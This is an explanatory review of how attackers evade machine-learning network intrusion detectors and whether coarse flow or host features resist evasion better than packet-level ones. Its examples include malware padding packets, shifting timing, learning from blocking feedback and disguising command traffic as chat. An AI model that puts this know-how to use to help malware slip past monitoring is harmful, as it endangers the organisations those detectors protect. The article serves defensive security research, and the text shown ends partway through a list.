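# Evasion of machine-learning network intrusion detectors, and how the level of detail in traffic features affects it

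## How a detector turns network traffic into features

A network intrusion detector watches the traffic on a computer network and raises an alert when some of it looks malicious. Organisations usually put one between their network and the internet, or between parts of their internal network. They use it to detect scans for weak machines, password guessing, malware, and floods of requests meant to knock a server offline. A product that also tries to stop attacks is called an intrusion prevention system.

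### Signatures, trained models and encryption

Signature matching is the older way to detect attacks. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2007) defines a signature as a pattern that corresponds to a known threat, such as an e-mail attachment named freepics.exe, a filename used by a known piece of malware. The detector compares each packet or log entry with a list of these patterns, so if the attacker renames the file freepics2.exe, the signature no longer matches.

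Instead of such a list, a detector based on machine learning uses a model that a training program has fitted to recorded traffic. If the recordings are labelled, the model learns to separate malicious traffic from benign. Without labels, it can learn what normal traffic looks like and give a high score to whatever deviates. Suppose web activity normally takes up 13% of the bandwidth at an organisation's border during working hours. A much larger share would trigger an alert, even if it came from an attack nobody had seen before. A harmless maintenance job that moves large files once a month might also trigger one if it never ran during the training period.

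*Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil et al., 2026) describes a shift from signatures to learned models over the past decade. But according to *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), neural networks are still used very little in practice, and detection from hand-chosen features remains the mainstream approach.

Encryption limits what either method can work with. A packet, the unit in which networks move data, has a header with addresses and other delivery details, and usually a payload, the application's own data. Encryption scrambles the payload, so a sensor on the network can no longer look for patterns in it. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* listed this among the main limitations of network detectors in 2007, and the limitation has grown since. In Chrome, for example, about 30–45% of traffic used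 HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol, in 2015, and roughly 95–99% did by 2020, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chrome to Make HTTPS Mandatory by Default in 2026*.

A detector can still see each packet's length, timing, direction and addresses. Detectors therefore moved towards using sizes, timing and counts, and privacy rules and the volume of traffic on fast links encouraged the same change. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* that a detector that ignores payloads is suited to attacks that show up as volume or repetition, such as scanning and flooding. It cannot detect an SQL injection, where the harm is in the text of a single database query.

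### From packets to an alert

The first step is to capture the traffic. A sensor either sits in its path or receives a copy, for instance from a spare port on a network switch. A sensor under heavy load may drop packets, so some information can be lost even at this step.

Next comes feature extraction. A feature is a number or category that a program computes from the traffic and passes to the model, and the granularity of the features is their level of detail. Take a connection of 100 packets averaging 200 bytes, which makes 20,000 bytes in all, and let it last 50 seconds. The table shows it at three levels, with made-up totals for the rest of the host's hour. (A host is any machine on the network.)

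| Granularity | What remains of the connection | What this step discards |
|---|---|---|
| Packets | 100 sizes, 100 arrival times, 100 directions | The content of the packets |
| Flow | 20,000 bytes, 100 packets, 50 seconds | The size and timing of each packet, and their order |
| Host, one hour | A share of 9,000,000 bytes, 12,000 packets and 150 connections | Which connection the bytes and packets belonged to |

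Packet-level detectors rarely feed the raw list of 300 values to a model. Kitsune, a detector that Han and colleagues chose as the state of the art, summarizes traffic with running statistics of packet size, count and timing variation over several time windows, gradually giving older packets less weight. It still counts as packet-based because it updates these statistics with every packet, so a packet's position in the sequence affects them.

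A flow is all the packets of one connection between two endpoints, summarised as a single record. Routers and switches can often produce these records themselves. The best-known format is Cisco's NetFlow, and IPFIX is the internet standard that continues its version numbering. *IPFIX Protocol Specification* (Claise et al., 2013) defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during a certain time interval and share certain properties. *Improving Network Flow Definition and Applicability* (2018) quotes almost the same definition from NetFlow version 9. The shared properties are traditionally the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports (numbers that identify the application at each end), and the transport protocol.

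Those five properties identify one direction of a conversation, so a two-way connection yields two records unless the equipment pairs them. The example adds the two together. Equipment may also sample packets, and a router that inspects one in ten would report the example connection as about 10 packets and 2,000 bytes.

A flow record leaves out detail, so two different connections can produce the same record. Suppose one connection sends 100 packets of 200 bytes each at even intervals over 50 seconds. Another sends 50 packets of 40 bytes and 50 packets of 360 bytes in two bursts, one at the start and one at the end of the 50 seconds. Both produce the record "20,000 bytes, 100 packets, 50 seconds", so no model that works from this record can tell them apart. Adding the standard deviation of packet size would distinguish them, because it is 0 bytes for the first connection and 160 bytes for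 the second. "Flow-level" thus covers a range of detail, from three totals to a long list of statistics for each connection.

In the hourly summary, the connection supplies about 0.8% of the packets and 0.2% of the bytes, and the summary doesn't separate them from the rest. But a host summary also combines information from separate flow records. El Mahdaouy and colleagues stress that evidence of real attacks is often spread over many flows and hosts, across minutes or days. For example, an infected machine may contact its controller once a minute, a pattern known as beaconing. Each of the 60 connections in an hour can look ordinary, and a model that judges flows one at a time can't detect the repetition. A count of connections per host and destination would show it. El Mahdaouy and colleagues list scanning and high-volume abuse as the attacks that per-host windows suit, and note that these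 windows need more memory as the number of hosts grows.

Granularity also affects a detector's observation window, which is the number of packets or the length of time it covers before it decides. A packet-based detector could flag the example connection within its first few packets. A flow-based detector normally has to wait until the equipment closes the record, which here happens after 50 seconds or more, and an hourly summary may come most of an hour later.

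In the last two steps, the model turns the features into a score, often a probability that the traffic is malicious, and the detector alerts a human analyst or another program if the score passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a flow record that scores 0.83 produces an alert and one that scores 0.41 does not. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Han and colleagues write the whole process from traffic to score as two functions. Extraction *E* turns traffic *t* into a list of features, *f* = *E*(*t*), and the classifier *C* turns the features into a score, *C*(*f*).

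### Evasion, and what the attacker knows

Evasion means changing malicious traffic so that a trained detector labels it benign but it still works as the attacker intended. It happens after training, when the model is in use, and NIST (2025) uses this timing to distinguish it from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. Malware is adaptive if someone has adjusted its traffic in response to a detector, or to a model used as a substitute for one.

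Some research on detectors deliberately excludes this threat. *BARS* (2026), a method of choosing features to reduce false alarms, assumes that attackers use known kinds of attack and common tools and do not react to the detector, on the grounds that most malicious traffic in today's deployments fits that description. This assumption is reasonable for work on false alarms, but results that depend on it cannot show how well a detector works against malware that adapts.

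Researchers who do study evasion intervene at one of two points in the pipeline. In a feature-space experiment they alter the numbers in *f* and give them to the model without producing any packets. In a traffic-space experiment they alter packets, live or recorded, and compute the features again from the result. The difference matters because extraction does not run backwards. Many different connections lead to one list of features, as the two connections above do, and some lists correspond to no possible connection. Suppose a feature-space experiment lowers the example's total from 20,000 bytes to 2,000 and leaves the count at 100 packets. The average is now 20 bytes. An ordinary TCP packet, the kind that carries most web traffic, needs at least 40 bytes for its headers alone, so the model has just passed judgment on a connection that nobody could make. (Attackers face other limits too,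 since the altered traffic has to keep working.)

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that changing features directly reveals little about what an attacker can achieve on a real network. Supporters of such feature-space tests see them as a measure of the model alone. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) takes this view. It concedes that some of its altered records may match no real traffic, but argues that its changes, at most 0.1 on a normalised scale, are small enough for an attacker to plausibly make. The real size of a change depends on the range the scale covers. If 1 stood for a million bytes, a change of 0.1 would be 100,000 bytes, five times the example connection's total.

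Experiments also differ in how much the imagined attacker knows. NIST distinguishes three levels:

- Full knowledge, or "white-box": the attacker knows the training data, the design of the model and its settings. Few real attackers are in this position, and researchers assume it mainly to learn how bad the worst case is.
- Partial knowledge, or "gray-box": anything in between. The attacker may know which features the detector uses, or have data similar to its training data, but lack the model.
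- No knowledge, or "black-box": the attacker knows little or nothing of the inner workings, though they may be able to submit traffic and observe the verdict.

Studies use the labels "black-box" and "gray-box" differently. The gray-box attacker of Han and colleagues knows the exact features but never learns any of the detector's verdicts, whereas a black-box attacker under NIST's definition may learn them. The access a study gives its attacker is therefore more informative than the label. An attacker without the model can still train a substitute and prepare changes against it, hoping they also work on the real detector. Han and colleagues note that designers often publish their features, which makes it more plausible that an attacker would know them.

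### Measuring accuracy and evasion

Suppose a test contains 10,000 connections, 100 malicious and 9,900 benign. The detector raises 150 alerts, 90 on malicious connections and 60 on benign ones.

- **Precision** is the share of alerts that are correct: 90 of 150, or 0.60.
- **Recall** is the share of malicious connections that the detector catches: 90 of 100, or 0.90. Some authors call it the true positive rate.
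- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here that is 1.08 ÷ 1.50, or 0.72. It is high only if both are high.
- **False positive rate** is the share of benign connections that set off an alert: 60 of 9,900, or about 0.6%.

Malicious connections are so rare that four in ten of this detector's alerts are false, even though its false positive rate is only 0.6%. Their rarity also makes the percentage of correct verdicts nearly useless as a measure, since this detector gets 99.3% right and one that never raised an alert would get 99.0%. All these figures describe clean accuracy, meaning performance on traffic that nobody has altered to evade the detector.

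The **evasion rate** is the share of previously detected malicious traffic that the detector misses after the attacker alters it. If the detector first catches 90 of 100 malicious connections, and catches only 63 of those 90 after they are altered, it misses 27, so the evasion rate is 27 of 90, or 30%. The 10 connections it missed from the start do not count.

Not all studies use this definition. Han and colleagues report it alongside a stricter version that also counts alerts on any packets the attacker added as cover, because cover traffic that sets off alerts has partly failed. They also report the average fall in the model's score, which can mislead on its own. A score that drops from 0.99 to 0.60 has fallen by 39%, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still catches the traffic.

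Detectors of different granularity are also hard to compare because they count different things. If a packet-based detector flags 30 of the example's 100 packets, its recall by packets is 0.30, although an analyst would have 30 alerts for the same connection. A flow-based detector classifies the whole connection once, correctly or incorrectly.

A low evasion rate also doesn't prove that a detector is good. A detector that catches 10 of the 100 malicious connections, and the same 10 after the attacker's changes, has an evasion rate of zero but is nearly useless because it misses the other 90. Evaluations should therefore report clean accuracy alongside the evasion rate. The question about granularity is whether detectors that use coarse traffic summaries are harder to evade than detectors that use per-packet detail, and how much clean accuracy the coarse ones lose.

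## What attackers change in their traffic, and what limits them

An attacker has to send different packets to change the features a detector computes. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes this as adding, delaying or otherwise modifying packets. Published attacks change the timing, size or number of packets, or make the traffic resemble that of an ordinary application such as a chat program. Imitating an application usually involves the other three changes.

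The example connection has 100 packets of 200 bytes over 50 seconds. Delaying packets changes the gaps between them and may lengthen the flow, but the record still shows 20,000 bytes and 100 packets. If the attacker pads each packet with 50 bytes of filler, the total rises to 25,000 bytes. If they send 100 extra packets of 40 bytes, it rises to 24,000 and the packet count doubles. These changes barely affect the summary of the host's hour, where 5,000 bytes of padding is less than 0.1% of the 9,000,000. To change that summary noticeably, the attacker has to change what the host does across many connections.

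*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) sorts flow features by who controls them. The attacker directly controls features such as the packets, bytes and duration on their own side. They can only indirectly influence statistics that combine several flows, by repeating some behaviour. The remote machine or the network determines the rest.

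### Limits on the changes

Malware can usually add traffic more easily than remove it, because it has data it must send. If copying out a file takes 20,000 bytes, the malware can pad the transfer to 25,000, but cutting it to 2,000 would lose most of the file. Splitting the file over ten connections would make each one smaller but leave the host's hourly total about the same.

An attacker who can only add traffic can raise a total but not lower it. Averages can move either way. For example, adding 100 packets of 40 bytes to a connection with 100 packets averaging 200 bytes lowers the average packet size to 120 bytes. The limit on totals helps the defender only where malicious traffic has larger totals than normal traffic, as in a flood, because malware whose connections are smaller than normal can pad them.

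The altered traffic also has to obey network protocols. Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, ran seven standard algorithms for fooling models on NSL-KDD, an old public set of connection records. They then discarded altered records that broke basic rules, for example by pairing a service with a protocol it doesn't run on. Up to 80.3% of the altered records were invalid, depending on the algorithm. With only valid records left, their measure of the model's vulnerability fell by 52% to 99.8% for most algorithms. This is good evidence that tests which ignore the rules exaggerate the danger, but weaker evidence about real attackers, who would follow the rules from the start.

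Traffic can obey every protocol and still fail as an attack. Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *SoK*, a review of 98 publications, give the example of Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by holding many connections open. The server in their example closes any connection that stays silent for 30 seconds, and the attack's packets arrive 20 to 30 seconds apart. They consider three altered versions, all of which a model might label benign:

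- With gaps of 22 to 28 seconds, the attack still works.
- With gaps of 18 to 32 seconds, the server can close the connection before the next packet arrives, so the attack is harmless.
- With a shortest gap of 26 seconds and a longest of 24, the traffic cannot exist.

When malware scans or attacks someone else's server, that server determines the size and speed of its replies. The attacker has more freedom with command-and-control traffic, the messages between infected machines and the attacker's own server, because they control both ends. A feature such as "bytes received" may therefore be harder to change during a scan than in command-and-control traffic.

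Changing traffic also takes time and bandwidth. In a test reported in *The Role of Learning in Attacking Intrusion Detection Systems* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and McDaniel, 2026), the most successful of the trained attack programs added about 13,400 bytes, 16 packets and 19 seconds to the average flow. A 19-second delay hardly matters to malware that checks for commands once an hour, but it would badly slow a program that guesses passwords. Other attacks need less modification, and Liu and colleagues report a success rate above 96.65% against six detectors with no more than ten modification steps in any test.

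Imitating an application convincingly is harder than matching a few of its traffic statistics. *The Parrot is Dead* (Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov, 2013) examined systems that disguise censored internet traffic as Skype or ordinary web traffic, and found that even a weak local censor could easily tell the disguised traffic from the real thing. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, the paper lists 12 requirements that an imitation must meet at once, including correct handling of errors, and a censor needs to find only one failure. A detector with only flow totals can't check most of the 12, so this result favours detectors with detailed data.

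Disguising traffic to evade one detector may also expose it to another. *Tracing the Chain* (2026), which deals with intruders who relay their connections through several machines, suggests that traffic made very regular for this purpose would probably look unlike normal use of the same protocol. An anomaly detector might then catch it.

### What evasion would cost a botnet

Some changes that attackers could make to their traffic may not be worth making. *Towards Systematic Evaluation of the Evadability of Bot/Botnet Detection Methods* (Stinson and Mitchell, 2008) rated six detectors by how much of a burden evading them would be for a botnet. A botnet is a group of infected machines, or bots, that carry out an attacker's commands, and its owner may rent it out to others.

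Attackers are limited partly by the programming effort a change requires. The effort is "low" if the attacker doesn't have to touch the bot's source code, "medium" if a ready-made kit for building bots can make the change, "high" if the code needs only small direct edits, and "very high" if the edits are extensive or complicated.

The other cost is lost usefulness. Stinson and Mitchell consider how many types of attack the botnet can carry out, how much notice it needs, how many bots take part, how many attacks it can run per hour, and how closely the bots can synchronise. They gave usefulness more weight than effort when they chose the best way to evade each detector:

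| Detector | What it relies on | Change that evades it | Effort | Lost usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer | Flow statistics and timing | Noise in packets or flows | High | None |
| Rishi | Text patterns in chat messages that control bots | Encryption | Medium | None |
| Karasaridis | Flow statistics and visible attacks | Noise in packets or flows | High | None |
| BotSwat | How programs on the infected machine use data from the network | Hiding where the data came from | High | None |
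| BotHunter | Several suspicious events within a short time | Spreading the events out | High | Fewer attacks per hour |
| BotMiner | Hosts with similar flow statistics and similar attacks | Noise in packets or flows | High | None |

BotHunter is the only detector whose evasion would make the botnet less useful. The three detectors that rely on flow statistics all have the same weakness. They include BotMiner, which uses averages per flow and the number of flows per hour, and was rated no better for using such coarse features. However, these ratings are judgements about how much evasion would burden the attacker. They assume, in the attacker's favour, that the attacker knows the detection algorithm in detail and that the command channel is idle most of the time, so extra traffic in it does no harm.

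Stinson and Mitchell conclude that the most resilient detectors rely on traits a botnet needs rather than ones current bots happen to have. Most botnets could give up synchronised behaviour. Of the eleven types of botnet attack they list, only floods from many machines need bots to act within seconds of each other.

### What an attacker could realistically know

An attacker also has to find out which changes would help. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, offer a framework for judging whether an attacker could really have the knowledge and access that a study assumes. Their attacker already controls at least one machine inside the network. They consider five kinds of power:

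- Training data: the attacker may be able to read it or add to it. This is unlikely, because the organisation guards it closely or the vendor keeps it elsewhere.
- Features: partial knowledge is realistic, since detectors use similar features and an expert can guess many of them. Full knowledge is hard to get.
- The model: knowledge of its internal settings is unlikely. Few devices can even contact the machine that runs it.
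- Feedback: the attacker may learn how the detector judged their traffic, but usually with many limitations.
- Depth of change: altering real traffic is realistic. To alter feature values directly, the attacker would need control of the detector itself, and with that they would have no need for evasion.

The most realistic attacker therefore alters real traffic with partial knowledge of the features and none of the other powers.

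Apruzzese and colleagues assess a 2019 attack by Wu and colleagues on botnet detectors. A program learned by trial and error to add redundant data to malicious packets, and it evaded detection in almost 80% of cases. The attacker has no access to the training data or the model, guesses which features the detector uses, and changes real packets, so the attack is realistic on four of the five counts. The fifth, feedback, is harder to satisfy because the program observes the detector's verdict on every attempt. It needed only dozens of attempts, which Apruzzese and colleagues think would be unlikely to prompt an investigation. But to see the verdicts, the attacker would still need either their own copy of the detector or a target that blocks traffic automatically. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore rate the attack as realistic but less feasible than one that works without feedback.

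Apruzzese and colleagues tabulate attacks published up to March 2021. Only 5 of the 39 entries alter traffic, while the other 34 alter feature values. *DeepRed* (2025) still listed unrealistic threat models among the field's critical shortcomings.

### What "adaptive" has meant

Researchers have used "adaptive" to describe attackers with very different abilities. Stinson and Mitchell's adaptive attacker is a programmer who knows how the detector works and rewrites the bot accordingly. In *Tracing the Chain*, the adaptive attacker has a copy of the model or a reasonable substitute. Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024) use the word in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* for attacks designed to get past detection techniques, and note that research on detectors has only partly addressed them.

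Rigaki and Garcia (2018), in *Bringing a GAN to a Knife-Fight*, built malware that adjusted its own traffic while it ran. They modified Flu, an open-source program for controlling computers remotely, so that its messages to its server resembled Facebook chat. A neural network trained on 217 flows of real chat set the size and duration of each flow and the wait before the next. A router between the malware and the internet ran an intrusion prevention system called Stratosphere, which blocked flows whose duration, size and regularity did not match its own model of Facebook chat. Every five minutes the malware tested whether it could still reach the internet, and the result could trigger more training.

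Stratosphere blocked the malware in 44% of the five-minute periods after brief training of the network, and in none after the longest training. But after the longest training, it had judged the traffic and let it through in only 63% of the periods. In the rest, the malware had sent too few flows for a decision. The disguise also slowed the malware, which normally contacted its server 75 to 100 times in five minutes. The best disguised versions averaged somewhat more than five contacts. Rigaki and Garcia consider this acceptable for an attacker with many infected machines, who can tolerate small delays.

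Feedback from being blocked contributed little, since blocking fell to zero with a neural network trained only on recorded chat traffic. When Rigaki and Garcia tested feedback separately, starting from 35 examples, the results improved gradually, but the gain was not statistically significant. They attribute it more to the additional training than to the additional data. The experiment is good evidence that real malware can imitate the flow statistics one detector measures and keep working, but much weaker evidence that it can learn from being blocked.

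Later attacks rely more on interaction with the target. Liu and colleagues train their attack using only whether the target system blocks the traffic. *Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion* (2026) also uses "adaptive" to mean repeated interaction with a detector, and compares attackers who differ in how much they can see of the detector's features.

### Why feedback is scarce

A detector normally sends its alerts to a security administrator, so the attacker doesn't see them. The attacker may learn that an attempt was detected only after someone reviews the alert and acts on it, which can take a long time. Each attempt also puts more suspicious traffic on the network, which other defences may detect. Spacing out the attempts reduces that risk, but the campaign can then take days or weeks.

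Apruzzese and colleagues identify three ways around this. The attacker could break into the detector's console or logs, which is unlikely. They could buy the same commercial product and experiment on it in private, but they would have to know which product the target uses and reproduce its network. Or the detector could be connected to a system that blocks malicious traffic automatically, in which case the attacker can see which connections get through.

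Researchers disagree about how much attackers can learn from a detector's responses. Liu and colleagues argue that detection systems often drop or slow malicious traffic, which gives an outside attacker a usable signal. Apruzzese and colleagues agree that automatic blocking is common, but point out that the attacker must know that the detector controls the blocking and will block this particular traffic. The signal also depends on the installation, since a detector that only raises alerts reveals very little. Blocking traffic stops attacks sooner but also lets attackers test their changes.

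An attacker can also train a program before the attack. Domico and colleagues' programs train on a substitute model and then need no feedback from the real detector, though they work best when the attacker has traffic from the target network and knows which model the detector uses.

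## The theoretical case for and against coarse features

The word "coarse" covers three design choices. A detector may summarise traffic in larger units, for instance by replacing the example connection's 100 packet sizes with their total, 20,000 bytes. It may use a longer observation window before classifying traffic, such as all 50 seconds of the connection instead of the first two. Or it may use fewer or less precise features, such as a total rounded to the nearest 10,000 bytes. Larger units and lower precision discard information, while a longer window adds it by including more packets.

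Real detectors often combine a large unit with a long window. An hourly host summary has both, so if it is hard to evade, either could be the reason. An experiment on coarseness alone has to keep the window fixed, because lengthening the window is a different defence.

Some researchers also call features coarse because they come from packet headers rather than payloads. Nadeem, Hammerschmidt and colleagues (2019) use the word this way in *Beyond Labeling* to describe the features in MalPaCA, a program that groups malware connections by behaviour. MalPaCA uses the size and timing of each of the first 20 packets, which are fine-grained features by all the other definitions.

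### Why coarse features might be harder to evade

Averaging dilutes a change to a single packet. If an attacker enlarges one packet of the example connection by 1,000 bytes, that packet becomes six times its usual size, but the mean size of the 100 packets rises only from 200 to 210 bytes. The change might alter the verdict of a detector that uses individual packet sizes, but probably not that of a detector that uses the mean.

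Some other statistics that describe the whole flow change much more than the mean. The maximum packet size jumps from 200 bytes to 1,200, and if all the packets were originally the same size, the standard deviation rises from 0 to about 100 bytes.

The mean offers no such protection when every packet changes in the same direction. Padding each packet by 50 bytes raises the mean by 50 bytes. The mean of 100 packets also varies much less than the size of a single packet (about a tenth as much, if the sizes are independent), so a 50-byte shift that would be unremarkable in one packet can move the mean from a typical malicious value to a typical benign one.

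Totals may also be hard to change because they reflect what the malware has to do. A program that copies out a file can't shrink the file, but it can usually divide it into packets of many different sizes. Stinson and Mitchell's advice to rely on traits that a botnet needs is therefore a reason to prefer totals to packet sizes, at least where the malicious total is larger than the benign one and padding cannot help.

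Changing one summary also tends to change others. If the attacker lowers the example connection's average packet size by adding 100 small packets, the total rises and the rate doubles from 2 packets a second to 4. To restore the rate, the attacker has to double the duration to 100 seconds. This is a real obstacle for someone who adjusts features one at a time, but less of an obstacle for someone who copies a complete benign record, because average size and rate are both calculated from bytes, packets and duration. Once those three match, all their ratios match too, so adding more ratios to the record doesn't help the defender.

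Finally, summaries can include traffic that the attacker does not control, such as a server's replies or traffic from other programs on an infected machine. An attacker who can't observe that traffic can't calculate exactly what the detector will measure. But combining traffic also helps the attacker, because a small connection may go unnoticed in an hourly total without any disguise.

### Why they might be easier to evade

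A coarse record gives the attacker less to imitate. The attacker has to match only three numbers to imitate a benign flow record with three totals, compared with 300 to imitate the example connection packet by packet.

Coarse features can also make malicious and benign traffic identical. For example, a benign connection with 50 packets of 40 bytes and 50 of 460 bytes carries 25,000 bytes in total. An attacker who starts with the usual 100 packets of 200 bytes, and can pad each by up to 50 bytes, can reach the same total. If the durations also match, the two flow records are the same, so a detector that uses only these records must either miss the attack or raise a false alarm on the benign connection. A detector that sees packet sizes can still separate them, because padding cannot shrink a 200-byte packet to 40 bytes.

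Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied how attackers can exploit what a detector ignores. Their example was pH, a detector that runs on the protected machine and watches system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system. pH learned which short sequences of calls were normal. It registered that a program had opened a file but not which file, so opening a harmless library looked the same as opening the password file.

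Wagner and Soto coined the term "mimicry attack" for an attack disguised as normal behaviour. They took an attack that pH detected and found a variant, padded with irrelevant system calls, that fitted the learned sequences with no mismatches. They had to change some of what the attack did, and they checked only the sequence of calls, without running a working attack on a protected machine. They advised designers to record more about each call and to model normal behaviour as precisely as possible, because imprecision gives attackers more ways to avoid detection.

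However, more detail does not always help the detector much. In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006) tested PAYL, a detector that records how often each byte value occurs in normal payloads. They evaded it by disguising an attack so that its byte frequencies resembled those of normal web traffic. A finer version of PAYL counts pairs of neighbouring bytes, which preserves some information about order. Fogla and colleagues proved that finding a simple substitution that matches the pair frequencies exactly is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, but an approximate match was enough to evade this version too.

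The finer version of PAYL gave the disguised attacks higher anomaly scores, but it also needed much higher thresholds to avoid false alarms on normal traffic. Fogla and colleagues judged it only marginally better at detecting the attacks. The attacker needed 18 to 40 normal packets to learn the finer profile, compared with 8 to 14 for the coarser one. These numbers don't carry over to detectors that use sizes and timing, because PAYL analyzes payloads, which encryption now usually hides. The threshold problem could carry over, because a more detailed model also gives benign traffic higher anomaly scores.

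Coarse features may also make a detector less accurate when nobody is trying to evade it, because averaging can hide differences between connections. Nadeem and colleagues grouped malware connections by the sequences of sizes, gaps and port numbers in their first 20 packets, then by summaries such as average size and average gap. On average, 8.3% of the connections in each group did not belong there when the researchers used sequences, compared with 57.5% when they used summaries. The comparison somewhat favours sequences, because the researchers decided what belonged together by looking at plots of those same sequences, and the summaries left out port numbers. The task was also to sort malware by behaviour, not to separate it from benign traffic.

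### The best fine detector is at least as good

A detector that uses fine features can reproduce the verdicts of any detector that uses coarse ones, which limits what coarse features can achieve. Let *f* be the fine features of some traffic, such as all 100 packet sizes, and let *c* be coarse features computed from them, such as the total. Then *c* = *h*(*f*), where *h* is the summarising step, in this case addition. A coarse detector applies some rule *D* to *c*. A fine detector can compute the same summary and apply the same rule, giving the verdict *D*(*h*(*f*)). The two detectors then agree on every connection, including those an attacker has altered.

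Every coarse detector therefore has an exact copy among the possible fine detectors, so the best fine detector is at least as hard to evade as the best coarse one at any given false positive rate. It may be harder to evade because it can also use details that *h* discards.

This argument holds only if the coarse features can be computed from the fine ones. A host's hourly total can't be computed from the packets of one connection, and a flow's exact totals can't be computed from Kitsune's running statistics, which give older packets less weight. The argument therefore can't be used to predict the outcome of Han and colleagues' tests of packet-level and flow-level feature sets.

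*A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao, 2023) shows more generally that a fixed feature extractor limits how robust any classifier built on it can be. The limit comes from collisions, in which altered examples from two classes have the same features, as the two connections of 25,000 bytes do. Training cannot fix a collision, because the classifier receives identical input in both cases.

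If coarse detectors are still harder to evade in practice, the reason must be how models learn. Suppose that every malicious connection in the training data begins with a 212-byte packet because of a quirk in the tool that generated the traffic. A model trained on packet sizes can score perfectly on unaltered traffic by checking for that packet, but an attacker can evade it by adding one byte to the packet. A model trained only on totals cannot rely on this quirk. The fine-grained model could also learn to ignore it, but ordinary training rewards accuracy on unaltered traffic and does not discourage use of the quirk.

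Researchers can measure how far trained models fall short of what is possible. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, 2019) derives the lowest error that any classifier could achieve against an attacker with given limits, and uses it to judge networks trained on three image datasets to resist attack. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to problems with more than two classes. With a similar calculation for traffic, researchers could tell whether a detector is weak because its features make evasion unavoidable or because its model uses good features badly.

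Better training may not close the gap, because a robust classifier can exist but be impractical to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a problem with many robust features, which a small change cannot flip, and one feature that an attacker can change. A learner can't work out how the correct label depends on the robust features without seeing the relevant combinations of them. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, reaching about a million with 20 two-valued features. Summarising reduces the number of features, so it could make a robust rule learnable from the available data. However, real traffic is presumably more regular than this construction, and summarising might also discard features that the robust rule needs.

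### Evidence from website identification

The best-known evidence that coarse features remain informative after traffic is disguised comes from privacy research. In *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You*, Dyer, Coull and colleagues (2012) considered an observer who tries to work out which web page someone is visiting from their encrypted traffic. The researchers applied nine countermeasures, mostly ways of padding packets, to recorded traffic and tested seven classifiers on the result.

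In the main tests, the observer chose among 128 known pages, so random guessing would succeed 0.7% of the time. Each classifier was trained on 16 recorded visits to each page and tested on 4 more, with the same countermeasure applied to all of them. The table shows the percentage of visits that each of six classifiers identified correctly. The last is a variant that Dyer and colleagues built for comparison. "Bursts" are runs of packets in one direction, whose sizes in bytes the classifier rounds to multiples of 600.

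| Features (and learning method) | No disguise | New random padding for each packet | Same random padding for all packets | Every packet padded to full size | Packet sizes imitate another page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of each packet length (naive Bayes) | 98.1 | 80.6 | 40.7 | 63.1 | 25.1 |
| Total time (naive Bayes) | 9.7 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 9.7 |
| Total bytes each way (naive Bayes) | 80.1 | 77.4 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 41.2 |
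| Total time, total bytes and bursts (naive Bayes) | 93.9 | 93.5 | 91.6 | 88.2 | 80.2 |
| Fine and coarse together (support vector machine) | 97.2 | 94.9 | 90.6 | 89.8 | 81.8 |
| Fine and coarse together (naive Bayes) | 98.2 | 93.7 | 59.1 | 91.7 | 76.8 |

On undisguised traffic, the classifier that combines the three coarse features is about four percentage points less accurate than the one that counts packet lengths. When packet sizes are altered to imitate those of another page, the coarse classifier is 55 points more accurate. Dyer and colleagues explain that padding changes a page's total traffic by much less than the typical difference between pages.

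The two kinds of random padding show the limits of dilution. Both add between 0 and 248 bytes to each packet and increase traffic by 7.1%. On a connection of 100 packets, choosing a new amount for each packet adds about 12,400 bytes, usually within 740 bytes of that, so the total remains predictable. Choosing one amount for all packets adds anywhere from 0 to 24,800 bytes. The classifier that uses only total bytes loses less than 3 points when the amount changes with each packet and 25 points when it is the same for all packets.

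The last two rows are relevant to the argument about *h*(*f*). With a support vector machine, a more elaborate learning method, the classifier with both fine and coarse features roughly equals or beats the coarse one in every column. With naive Bayes, a simple method that treats features as independent, nearly the same features give 59.1% when all packets receive the same padding, while the coarse features alone give 91.6%. The extra detail made naive Bayes much worse, and using a support vector machine instead recovered most of the loss. Dyer and colleagues call this result surprising and do not explain it. It is one exception among ten conditions, but it is consistent with the argument if coarse features help by preventing a model from relying on unreliable details.

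Hiding the coarse features required a lot of extra traffic. Dyer and colleagues simulated a countermeasure called BuFLO, which sends packets of one size at fixed intervals. The setting with the least overhead added 93.5% to the traffic, and the best classifier still identified 27.3% of visits because total time and total bytes could still leak. The setting that lowered this to 5.1% added more than 400%. At the lowest-overhead setting, fixing the packet sizes and intervals also made total time more revealing, because slower transfers exaggerated the differences between pages. The accuracy of the time-only classifier rose from 9.9% to 27.3%.

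The observer plays the detector's part in this parallel, and the person hiding their browsing plays the malware's. Several differences make the observer's task easier than a detector's:

- The classifiers trained on disguised traffic. A detector has normally never seen the altered malware.
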